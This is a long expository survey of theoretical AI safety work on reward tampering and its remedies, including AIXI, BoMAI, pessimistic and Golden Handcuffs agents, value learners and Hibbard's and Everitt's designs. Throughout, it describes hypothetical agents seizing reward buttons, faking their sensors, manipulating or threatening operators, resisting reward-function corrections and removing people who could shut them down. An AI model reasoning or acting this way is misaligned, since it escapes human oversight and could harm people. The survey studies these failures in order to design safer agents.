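The goal seeker halves the value of success with each step of delay, so it uses the box as a shortcut. If faking the goal takes three steps and achieving it takes ten, the agent uses the box once it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/128. By contrast, the knowledge seeker learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, a looser standard than theorems and proofs.

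They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. They compare the reward learner with a survival agent, which values only keeping its original code. In a simplified case, the reward learner's code can change only into a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the box put out zeros. The two agents then have the same best policy, because the reward learner's reward is fixed at 1 for as long as its code is intact, so it only has to keep the code intact.

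This counts against the idea of a blissful, inert agent. The reward learner only has to falsify one number, its reward, so its other observations stay accurate. Ring and Orseau note that, unlike a human drug user, it can still reason. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker are more like addicts, because they have to replace their observations and so can no longer see the world as it is. To keep this up for long, the goal seeker would probably make itself safe first, and Ring and Orseau mention that it could do so by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

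Those options are open to AIXI as well, so it wouldn't necessarily kill anyone. It might keep the operator content with good work while it holds the button, as long as that was the safest course. But people can break an agreement, which leaves some risk to AIXI's reward, and its equation gives no weight to their welfare except as it affects that reward. This indifference is dangerous when AIXI is also able to remove the risk.

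Ring and Orseau also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. Once it considers an action likely enough to get its code deleted, it never tries that action again, even if the threat has gone. If an operator used this avoidance to protect the button, the agent would also have reason to disarm the people who could delete it.

### Replacing the people who give the reward

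In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey identifies the same danger from a more general premise. He argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. According to Muehlhauser and Hibbard, such an agent will try to replace the people who reward it with a mechanism that rewards it more reliably.

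This argument holds even if the operator is careful and kind. A conscientious operator gives less than the maximum reward when the work falls short and may one day stop giving reward altogether, whereas a weight on the high-reward key would keep the reward at its maximum.

As an alternative to reward maximisers, Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value. Tyler (2011) started a newsgroup thread named after the paper, in which Curt Welch accepted Dewey's case against reward maximisers but thought it proved more than Dewey realised. Welch argued that any machine that maximises a value needs hardware to compute that value, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will see that it could alter the hardware. Classifying the hardware as part of the agent rather than the environment makes no difference.

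Tyler agreed that machines of this kind would probably tamper with their evaluations unless designers took special care, but he denied that every such machine would have to. Designers can build the goal into an agent if the component that judges results is part of it, whereas an agent with an outside judge has to infer the goal from a signal.

Welch's argument applies to a machine that maximises whatever number its evaluator outputs. AIXI is such a machine, because its only measure of an outcome is the reward it receives. The argument is weaker against a machine that judges the consequences of tampering by its current goal, as Dai's paperclip machine does, although such a machine may be hard to build.

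## Designs that keep the operator and restrict the agent

AIXI has reason to seize control of its reward because it counts reward far into the future and accepts any plan, however strange, that raises the expected total. A designer can try to change either feature while a human operator still supplies the reward. The simplest change is to shorten the horizon over which the agent counts reward.

### Short horizons

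Hutter may have proposed an extreme version of this himself. In the exchange about whether Hutter ever conceded that AIXI would seize its reward button, Yudkowsky recalled that Hutter had answered this worry with a variant of AIXI that discounts future reward very steeply. This agent stays in its box and presses its own button as long as it expects no disturbance in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised if Hutter had forgotten the proposal, but his recollection is the only evidence for it.

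Suppose such an agent earns 1 unit of reward per second by pressing the button and learns that in $n$ seconds somebody will take the button away for good. It can prevent this if it stops pressing for one second to do something else. It then loses 1 unit of reward now and saves future reward worth $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor per second.

| Discount factor per second | Most distant disturbance worth preventing |
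|---|---|
| 0.755 | 5 seconds |
| 0.9 | 21 seconds |
| 0.99 | 458 seconds |
| 0.999 | 6,904 seconds (nearly two hours) |

Steep discounting weakens the agent's motive to guard the button but does not remove it. If the agent loses only 0.001 units through prevention, the limit in the first row rises from 5 seconds to 29. The agent will also take any route to the button that works within a second or two, and once it holds the button, it does no work for anyone.

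A fixed cut-off is stricter, because the agent ignores any reward after the cut-off, however easily it could secure it. An agent with a short cut-off is called myopic. It can still be useful for long-term projects, because the operator can ask for a twenty-year plan and reward the agent today according to how good the plan looks. However, the plan will then be only as good as the operator's judgement.

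### BoMAI and the sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) combine a cut-off with physical isolation. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), works in episodes of $m$ steps and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with the operator. At each step, BoMAI prints a short text on a screen, and the operator types back a text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

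Suppose an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.8 at each. If BoMAI persuades the operator at step 40 to go out and seize power on its behalf, it loses 48 units of reward from the remaining 60 steps. It gains nothing, because that episode's rewards are final by the time anything happens outside. A takeover of the outside world therefore lowers BoMAI's reward even if it is certain to succeed, whereas in the takeover calculation an attempt raised expected reward once its chance of success was high enough.

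This design's safety comes from the room and the cut-off. Cohen and colleagues write that "having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". The operator is there to reward work that no program can score, such as a good argument or a promising research agenda. For simple tasks, an automatic reward-giver would be enough.

### Why a person does the exploring

BoMAI also needs a way to learn what works, but exploring by itself would be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows the danger for agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since any untested course of action might be the best. Therefore, unless the agent can get nearly perfect reward forever, every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happens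 at some point or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about.

Cohen gave a blunter example in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that invited criticism of BoMAI. He wrote that a curious agent would have to try killing everyone just to check that this wasn't a cheat code.

BoMAI therefore leaves exploration to a mentor, a person other than the operator who can choose actions on its behalf. Each episode goes as follows:

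1. BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn, about the world and about the mentor's habits, if the mentor takes over.
2. With a probability proportional to that expected information (and never above 1), the mentor chooses every action in the episode.
3. Otherwise BoMAI takes the single most probable hypothesis about the world and follows the plan that earns the most reward in this episode if that hypothesis is true.
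4. BoMAI updates its beliefs on what happened.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI calls the mentor falls to zero, because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would in the limit, and they expect it to do far better in practice. For instance, if the operator supplies enough data about cancer, BoMAI could learn to predict the effects of treatments and propose research that its mentor could never have thought of.

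Both proofs assume that BoMAI gives some prior weight to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. They say little about how long any of this takes. The proof bounds the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities by

$$\frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the constant that sets how readily BoMAI explores, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ measures its initial uncertainty, and the denominator is the product of the prior weights of the mentor's policy and the true world. If the policy and the world each take 100 bits to specify, the bound is about $10^{60}$ times the numerator. BoMAI may learn much faster than the bound implies, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

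### The memory cell

Even if outside power is useless to BoMAI, BoMAI also has to believe this, and it learns its beliefs from experience. The operator types a reward, and the computer stores it in a memory cell. BoMAI could form the hypothesis that its reward is what the operator typed, or the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the memory cell contains, even if somebody changes the cell later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well.

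This is the same problem as with the camera and the magic box, with the memory cell as a further point along the reward channel. If BoMAI came to favour the memory hypothesis, it might trick the operator into starting some process outside the sealed room that ends with a change to the cell, and the room would then protect nobody.

Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the prior. They represent each hypothesis as a program that can use unlimited memory between episodes but only $\ell$ cells during one. A program's prior weight includes the factor $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, so every extra cell lowers it. To print the rewards for an episode, the memory hypothesis must first use its $\ell$ cells to work out what BoMAI's actions will lead to in the outside world. The innocent hypothesis can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, so it should need fewer cells.

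If the memory hypothesis needs 20 more cells than the other hypothesis, setting $\beta=0.5$ divides its weight by about a million, and setting $\beta=0.01$ divides it by $10^{40}$. Experience never reduces this penalty as long as both hypotheses make the same predictions.

The theorem is that, as designers make $\beta$ smaller, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards BoMAI plans only with hypotheses on which its reward doesn't depend on the outside effects of its actions. This relies on the paper's Space Requirements Assumption, that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory during an episode than the true hypothesis.

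The assumption is plausible, since modelling a room and the world outside it should take more memory than modelling the room alone. However, there is little empirical evidence for it. Among agents that scored above the median on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, those for larger environments used more memory. The paper presents this only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. In addition, a severe penalty for memory use will make BoMAI slow to accept accurate hypotheses that need a lot of memory.

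The guarantee holds only from some unknown episode onward, and a single bad episode before then could be disastrous. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early, perhaps while the mentor is in charge, that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make detailed plans there.

### Objections from LessWrong

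Cohen awarded $365 in prizes for comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Dai, who had questioned Hutter about the evaluator in 2002, won the largest share. He pointed out that BoMAI still has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator, who is inside the room and enters the reward. The draft had described BoMAI as "benign", which Dai thought was too strong. The published title uses "unambitious" instead.

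Cohen accepted that BoMAI would manipulate the operator if it could. He argued that this wouldn't be catastrophic, so designers could adjust the set-up and try again. They might divide the room and have a second person watch the operator for signs of hypnosis, with the power only to end the episode.

Dai was less worried about hypnosis than about BoMAI persuading the operator of a world view on which it deserves generous rewards, which the operator might then go home and spread. Cohen replied that BoMAI gains nothing from what the operator does afterwards, so an outside catastrophe would have to happen by accident, which he considered unlikely. Dai answered that blocking one form of manipulation after another increases the chance of hitting on a form that does lasting harm. They didn't settle this. Cohen's distinction is important, since an accident is less likely than a plan, but the operator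 has to remember BoMAI's useful answers after leaving the room, and harmful ideas could get out the same way.

A related objection is that BoMAI's answers may not be useful, because it learns to give answers that look right to the operator before the episode ends. Dai imagined asking it whether a set of symptoms calls for emergency treatment. If BoMAI correctly answered yes, the operator would rush out and BoMAI would get 0 reward for the remaining steps, so it answers no. To fix this case, Dai suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any time, and Cohen agreed that a single reward could end the episode.

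The general problem of answers that merely look good is harder to fix. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected people who relied on such answers to fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. Cohen replied that an operator can learn between episodes. A cancer researcher could test a proposal and come back better able to recognise a bad one. The operator could also ask in the next episode for the best argument against the last answer. Dai noted that this argument would be designed to sound good too, so the operator would need a counter-argument to it, and the number of branches to check would grow exponentially.

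Another commenter argued that BoMAI will never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, because manipulation would then be the easier way to earn the reward. On this view, the design is safe because manipulation is easy. If designers made the operator incorruptible, BoMAI might find another way out, such as using its own circuits to affect things outside the room. Cohen disagreed, saying that the safety comes from the secure room, which leaves BoMAI with no goals outside it, and that the design isn't safe without one.

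The largest single prize, $120, went to a comment in which Dai suggested that BoMAI's most probable hypothesis might be a program that simulates an alien superintelligence. The aliens would predict BoMAI's percepts accurately for a long time, then change their predictions to make it do something harmful. Another commenter pointed out that the theorem allows this kind of failure any finite number of times, since each false prediction only lowers that hypothesis's weight. Cohen replaced the draft's prior before publication, but the published theorem still describes only what happens eventually.

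Cohen and colleagues also raise the worry that BoMAI could demand high reward by threatening to cause damage outside the room. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could make any threat empty by doing nothing after leaving. That works if the operator recognises the threat and sticks to doing nothing.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Some agents are meant to act in the world, so they can't be confined to a sealed room. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps a long horizon but is wary of anything that has never happened before.

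At each step their agent keeps hypotheses in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a number $\beta$ (a different quantity from BoMAI's penalty). It then picks the plan whose worst case under these hypotheses is best. The following example has four hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Value of the familiar plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
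| 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 1 |

AIXI averages over all four hypotheses and chooses the new plan, which it values at 0.93. With $\beta=0.85$, the pessimistic agent keeps only the first two hypotheses and also chooses the new plan. With $\beta=0.95$, it also keeps the third, which lowers the new plan's worst case to 0, so it stays with the familiar plan.

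An agent like this would hardly ever explore, so it too has a mentor. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, weighted by probability, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn under them. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst-case value is 0.

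The main safety result covers any event $E$ that a program can recognise within set limits of time and memory. If $E$ has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make it happen. The proof uses an imaginary world $\mu_E$ that matches the real one until $E$ first occurs and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. Before $E$ occurs, the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart from experience. As long as $\mu_E$ is among the hypotheses the agent keeps, its worst-case estimate of the reward after causing $E$ is 0, so it either does something else or calls the mentor.

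Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used a similar threat, but the designer had to specify the conduct it would enforce. Here the agent's hypotheses already include a threat for every event of the right kind, so the agent is wary of taking control of the reward channel for the first time even if nobody has defined what that means. The mentor doesn't need to recognise a takeover, only to refrain from one. This improves on an operator who tries to punish tampering, because that operator has to notice it first.

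The probability that the guarantee holds is at least $1-(1-\beta)/w(\mu_E)$, where $w(\mu_E)$ is the initial weight of the imaginary world. If that weight is 0.0005, perhaps after a long period in which the mentor made all the decisions, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.999995. For an event that takes many bits to describe, $\beta$ must be even closer to 1.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy still earns at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and that the rewards it actually receives never drop below some small positive amount. The proofs do not limit how long the agent may take to reach the mentor's level. The agent is also impossibly slow or cannot be run at all, except with very simple sets of hypotheses, and it is wary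 even of good things that have never happened before.

But the agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2. At every level of pessimism, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

That example also shows a weakness in the guarantee. Let $E$ be the moment when a statistician watching the choices becomes 99 per cent certain that they favour heads. This moment is sure to come, but a sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not take the action that causes it. The mentor therefore usually takes that action, by flipping heads after the agent has already chosen heads too often. The theorem covers only the final action, so an agent can create a situation in which its mentor's ordinary behaviour completes the harm.

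### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from a simpler change. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. Once the agent regularly receives rewards near 1, trying something new can increase its reward only slightly but, according to its prior, could reduce it to $-L$.

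If a plan has probability $p$ of leading to a reward of $-L$ at every step from now on, it is worth at most $1-(L+1)p$. With $L=999$, an agent that earns 0.8 from honest work will reject a plan that might earn 1 unless $p$ is below 1 in 5,000. In the takeover calculation with no risk of a cut-off, an attempt was worthwhile for the agent if its chance of success exceeded 80 per cent. If the agent expects $-L$ after a failure, that chance has to exceed 99.98 per cent.

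A mentor chooses the action whenever the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. These periods become longer but less frequent. Otherwise the agent maximises expected reward as AIXI does, but with its altered prior.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history and stops at the present moment. The shorter the program, the more novel the moment. "Stop when the agent first disconnects the camera" is a short instruction, so that moment is very novel, while a moment in the middle of a long routine has no such short description. At novel moments, the agent's prior gives noticeable weight to worlds in which everything goes wrong from then on.

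If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event $E$, and

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. This improves on the 2020 result in two ways. The event is ruled out completely, where the earlier theorem made it improbable, and the required $L$ doesn't depend on how complicated the true world is. But each additional bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. The proven limit on how often the agent defers to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to $L$, so protection against an event that takes ten more bits to describe multiplies that limit by about a thousand. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe a human loss of control.

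Unlike the 2020 agent, this agent also has a known rate of learning. Over $T$ steps, the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$. To get this result, Ebtekar and Cohen start a mentor's turn at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and let it last $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma=0.99$ and one step per second, this schedule requires a lot of human work.

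| Time since the start | Average length of a mentor's turn | Share of time under a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 230 steps | 70% |
| 32 years | 345 steps | 26% |
| 32,000 years | 461 steps | 4% |

A practical system would need a faster schedule or an automated mentor, and an automated mentor has to be trustworthy already.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. Nobody can compute the agent, and only experiments with approximations could show whether a useful balance between caution and performance exists. The agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad. It won't be the first to achieve any result that requires superhuman performance and is easy to describe, although such results are the reason to want a superintelligent agent. The mentors must also stay safe in situations that the agent has created. And the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor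 might be unable to stop.

### Imitation and quantilisation

A designer can keep an agent closer still to human behaviour by training it to imitate a person. A pure imitator doesn't plan to maximise a reward, so it has no incentive of its own to seize one. It does need to detect when its predictions are unreliable. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a version by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda that refuses to act when it is too uncertain about what the human would do.

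The drawback is that an imitator aims at human performance. One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thought this might be enough. If BoMAI can model the world well enough to simulate a person, the commenter asked, why not give the simulated person a very long time to think? Cohen replied that BoMAI would get more out of the same computation, and that plain imitation isn't competitive. He also doubted that imitation avoids hidden goals arising inside a learned model, since an imitator has to learn a predictive model too.

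Quantilisation, proposed by Jessica Taylor, lies between imitation and maximisation. The agent starts from a distribution of actions that a person might take, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. No action is then more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was for the person. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million choices, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ does it at most once in 10,000.

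The protection weakens with repetition. An agent that picks from the better half of its options at each of ten steps can make a disastrous sequence up to 1,024 times as probable as it was under the starting distribution. A smaller $q$ makes the agent more capable but less safe, and if tampering brings the highest reward, it will always be among the options the agent picks from. The starting distribution also has to be learned from examples. In unfamiliar situations, a learned imitator may give some probability to actions that no real person would take, and ranking by reward can then favour those actions.

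### The case for not building such agents

In *Science* in 2024, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued that developers should not build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long horizons. One of their main reasons is that tests can't show such an agent to be safe. The agent may recognise a test and behave well until the test is over, and testing an agent capable of escaping control is itself dangerous.

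The takeover calculation supports this point, since the agent's good conduct did not show how close the agent was to its threshold. The proposal would not cover a myopic agent such as BoMAI, because it doesn't plan over a long horizon.

A prohibition would also rule out any safe uses of such agents, and someone would have to set the limits on horizon and capability. It would have to bind every developer. A commenter on BoMAI had already objected that competing owners would be tempted to remove its safeguards and let it run continuously in the world. Cohen replied that a solution needs both technical designs and international treaties, and that researchers can work on them one at a time.

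In 2025, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell published a method that maximises reward while keeping the agent close to a demonstrated human policy. Golden Handcuffs followed in 2026, and its proofs hold for any discount factor below 1, so they cover agents with long horizons. Such a proof could in principle answer the objection about testing, because it doesn't depend on watching how the agent behaves. But it applies to an agent that nobody can run, and Ebtekar and Cohen list computable approximations and a way to prevent unsafe successors as future work.

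## Designs that place the goal outside the reward signal

BoMAI, the pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent all maximise a number that reaches them through the reward channel, so each needs a restriction that keeps it from pursuing that number directly. Another approach is to give the agent something else to maximise. Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent, and later researchers worked out several ways to do this. In their designs the agent values histories or states of the world, and anything the operator enters is at most evidence about that value.

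*Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference between a reinforcement learner and a value learner with an owner who keeps calling an AI's actions "friendly". The reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, whereas the value learner treats the word as a clue to what its goal is.

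These designs can keep AIXI's planning method and replace only the total reward, which is the term in square brackets in its equation. In the table, $h$ is a complete history, $z$ is a possible course of events in the world, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters of a reward function $R$.

| Design | What the agent maximises on average | In words |
|---|---|---|
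| AIXI | $r_k+\cdots+r_m$ | The rewards it receives |
| Fixed utility function | $U(h)$ | A built-in score for the history |
| Value learner | $\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$ | The score averaged over all the utility functions that might be right |
| Model-based utility | $\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(z)$ | The score of what has probably happened in the world |
| Current reward function | $\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_k)$ | Future states, scored by the reward function in force now |
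| Assistance | $\sum_t R(s_t;\theta_*)$ | Future states, scored by what a person really wants |

Someone has to supply the formula for scoring the world, so it matters both who supplies it and whether the agent still gains by tampering.

### Value learners

The designers of an agent with a fixed utility function must write down everything they want, a task the operator was supposed to spare them. Dewey's value learner, from *Learning What to Value*, makes this easier. Its designers list candidate utility functions and state how each possible history bears on which candidate is right. In an abstract that Tyler circulated, Dewey claimed only that the design conditions for value learners are in some ways less demanding than those for other agents.

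*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, explains the formula with a drone that has to bring a sandwich to its owner, who is equally likely to be at home or at work. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out where the owner is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scored plans with its current utility function, which gives the two destinations equal weight, going to either would be worth 0.5, and finding out first would lower this to 0.4. The value learner instead scores each history with the beliefs it would hold at the end of that history. After finding out, it would be certain which destination counts, so the plan to find out first is worth 0.9.

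The post also points out that $\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$ is itself just one function of the history. The agent therefore learns by a formula that its designers fixed in advance. The designers still have to specify the goal, but they can do so by stating what counts as evidence for a goal, without knowing the goal itself.

Critics replied that a value learner is itself a reward maximiser. One can define a "reward" that is 0 until the last cycle and then equals the value learner's score for the whole history. An agent that maximised this reward would choose the same actions as the value learner, so any argument against reward maximisers seems to apply to value learners too.

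The arithmetic is right, but it changes the meaning of "reward". AIXI's reward is part of its percept, so AIXI can raise it by changing what the environment sends. A formula calculates the redefined reward from a history. If the agent forces a 1 into the memory cell, its history includes that action, and a well-chosen formula gives that history a low score.

Welch's objection about altering the hardware still applies to a real value learner that plans to make its circuits output high scores, but not to one that only uses those circuits to compare possible futures.

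Even in theory, an AI whose goal lies outside the reward signal can still have a motive to tamper with the evidence it uses to learn that goal. The forum post describes an AI that flags handwritten nines while people correct its mistakes, and that could press a magic button to rewrite human brains. If the AI scores its actions by the utility function it will have after further corrections, it may well gain by pressing the button, because people with rewritten brains could approve of everything it flags. The post's remedy is to have the AI predict corrections with a model in which its own actions can't affect them. This works even if the model is false, though the post concedes that it looks like "weird doublethink".

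Approximations also cause problems. A machine that can plan only $N$ steps ahead has an incentive to make its next self plan $N-1$ steps ahead, and the one after that $N-2$, so that its later selves keep optimizing for the original $N$ steps.

### Scoring the world instead of the view

According to *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, another online post, replacing the reward with a utility function over everything the agent does and observes doesn't really solve the problem, because the function still has access only to what the agent can see. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker had this weakness and used the delusion box to fake its observations.

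In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard traces the weakness to utility functions that use only observations. His agent first uses its past actions and observations to find the most probable model of its environment. It then identifies the courses of events in that model that fit those actions and observations, and averages their utilities.

For example, an agent might have to deliver medicine to a clinic, where it can check the shelf through a camera. Delivering the medicine succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The agent could instead tape a photograph of a full shelf over the lens. If only the image counts, taping scores 1 and delivering scores 0.9. If the shelf itself counts, taping scores about 0, because the agent's model takes its actions into account and predicts that the shelf will be empty even though the image shows it full.

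Such an agent often has a reason to keep its camera clear, because better information about the world helps it raise its score. Hibbard notes that this holds only in a world that involves chance. If the world is deterministic and the agent has already learned how it works, the agent can predict every state without looking, so it places no extra value on continuing to observe.

The agent no longer has a motive to deceive its own sensors, provided that the score attaches to the right thing in its model. This is hard to ensure because a learned model doesn't come with a part labelled "medicine". Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which one model represents 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring formula written for one model would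 reward the opposite behaviour in the other. If the formula misreads some beliefs, the agent can also raise its score by bringing about situations that lead it to hold those beliefs.

Somebody also has to say which states are good. Hibbard doubts that people can write down their own values accurately and proposes that an AI learn them statistically, much as translation software improved when it learned from large samples of real language. But learning human values requires a powerful AI, which isn't safe until it has learned them, so he divides the work between two agents.

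In Hibbard's design, the first agent only observes and reports a model of the world, including the values of every person in it. Many human-level surrogate agents, which Hibbard assumes are safe, talk to people and act on its behalf. He proves that the first agent has no reason to do anything but report accurately, because its data are complete before it starts its calculation and nothing it reports can change them.

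The second agent acts, and it scores each possible future by asking the modelled people how good that future is. If it asked people as they would be in that future, it would gain by altering them. Suppose useful work leads to a world that people rate at 0.7, while drugging everyone leads to a world that its drugged inhabitants rate at 1. The agent would choose the drugs. Hibbard's design instead models people as they were before the agent acted, and has them explore the future world and rate it. They might rate the drugged world at 0.1, in which case the agent would choose the work.

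The design also fixes the list of people at the start, so the agent has no motive to create new people who are easier to please. The agent then averages over everyone with a formula that gives more weight to improvements for the worst off.

Hibbard admits that he has no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, and that visualising a world is different from living in it. He still argues that no action of this agent will cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction nearly the lowest possible value. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent would knowingly destroy humanity for a higher score. It is weaker against futures whose faults the modelled people can't see. They explore only a short stretch of each future, so they face the same difficulty as an operator judging superhuman work.

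Their values also go out of date as soon as real people change their minds. Hibbard suggests redefining the utility function periodically and acknowledges that this carries risks. The second agent's designers decide when to update, whom to count and how to average, so they still specify part of the goal.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can change the reward function, for instance by designing its own software update and installing it in place of the manufacturer's. Or it can falsify the function's input, like a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

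They analyse both with causal influence diagrams. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for something it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond shows what can affect it. The agent can have a reason to influence a circle only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that circle to a diamond. Finding such a chain does not prove that the agent has that reason.

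For a standard reward learner, such a chain runs from today's action to tomorrow's reward function and on to tomorrow's reward. The remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in 2007 for machines that can rewrite their own code, is to score all future states with the reward function in force when the agent makes its decision. Compared with ordinary reward maximisation, only the subscript changes:

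$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(s_t;\theta_t)\quad\text{becomes}\quad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(s_t;\theta_k)$$

The agent can raise its total on the left by changing the later settings $\theta_t$. Those settings don't appear on the right, and the agent can't change $\theta_k$ because it is already in the past.

The agent may still care about the later settings because they will guide its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects this error if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object.

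A standard reward learner switches both rewards to positive and collects everything. An agent that uses its current reward function and foresees the effect of a correction doesn't raise its own rewards, but it resists any change to the function, so it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.

The third option is for the agent to plan as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions, even though this is false. It then has no reason to prevent a correction or to seek one. It doesn't go around the user to avoid being corrected, and after the correction it collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no motive to influence its reward function, as long as nothing in the world responds directly to the function and the function scores only states of the world.

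These conditions can fail. If other agents can read its reward function, for example, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that doesn't resist corrections also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

Falsified input needs a separate remedy. A reward function that sees the agent's whole history could in principle give reward only while the agent follows one approved policy, but anyone who could write that function could install the policy directly. Everitt and colleagues see more promise in Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's beliefs about the world, and they show that one agent can combine this with the current reward function.

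Under stated assumptions, both motives to tamper can therefore disappear together. Whoever writes or trains the reward function must still specify the goal, a problem that Everitt and colleagues leave open. An operator with a button can't simply adopt the design, because the agent needs a function that it can apply to imagined futures, and a button gives a number only for what has happened. If the agent instead predicts what the operator would press, it can again satisfy its formula by influencing the operator.

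### When the agent can choose its teacher

An agent that learns its goal from people may, unlike AIXI, be able to steer itself towards a goal that is easy to achieve. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examined how an agent's existing values can lead it to manipulate the process that selects its new ones. He found that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but cautioned that this requirement may be too restrictive, since nobody yet knew of general agents of that kind.

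*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which Armstrong wrote with three colleagues, gives a precise condition. Let $\mu$ be a possible environment, and let $P(R\mid h)$ be the probability the agent gives to a reward function $R$ after history $h$. The learning process is uninfluenceable if it has the form

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The environment alone determines which reward function is right. The history is only evidence about which environment the agent is in, so asking a question can reveal the goal but can't create it.

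The paper's main example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right goal, and success as a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. If the parents are certain to agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. Suppose instead that the child knows the mother favours banking and the father medicine. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father leads to 1, so the child asks the mother and thereby chooses its goal instead of learning it.

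The child asks the mother even if doing so subtracts 1 from its score whichever career is right, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Asking her is then worse under each goal taken separately, but it is still the best plan for a child that scores itself by the goal it ends up with.

The same calculation applies to an agent with only one operator. If the operator would name the hard goal when asked a neutral question but the easy goal when asked a leading one, the agent gains by asking the leading question.

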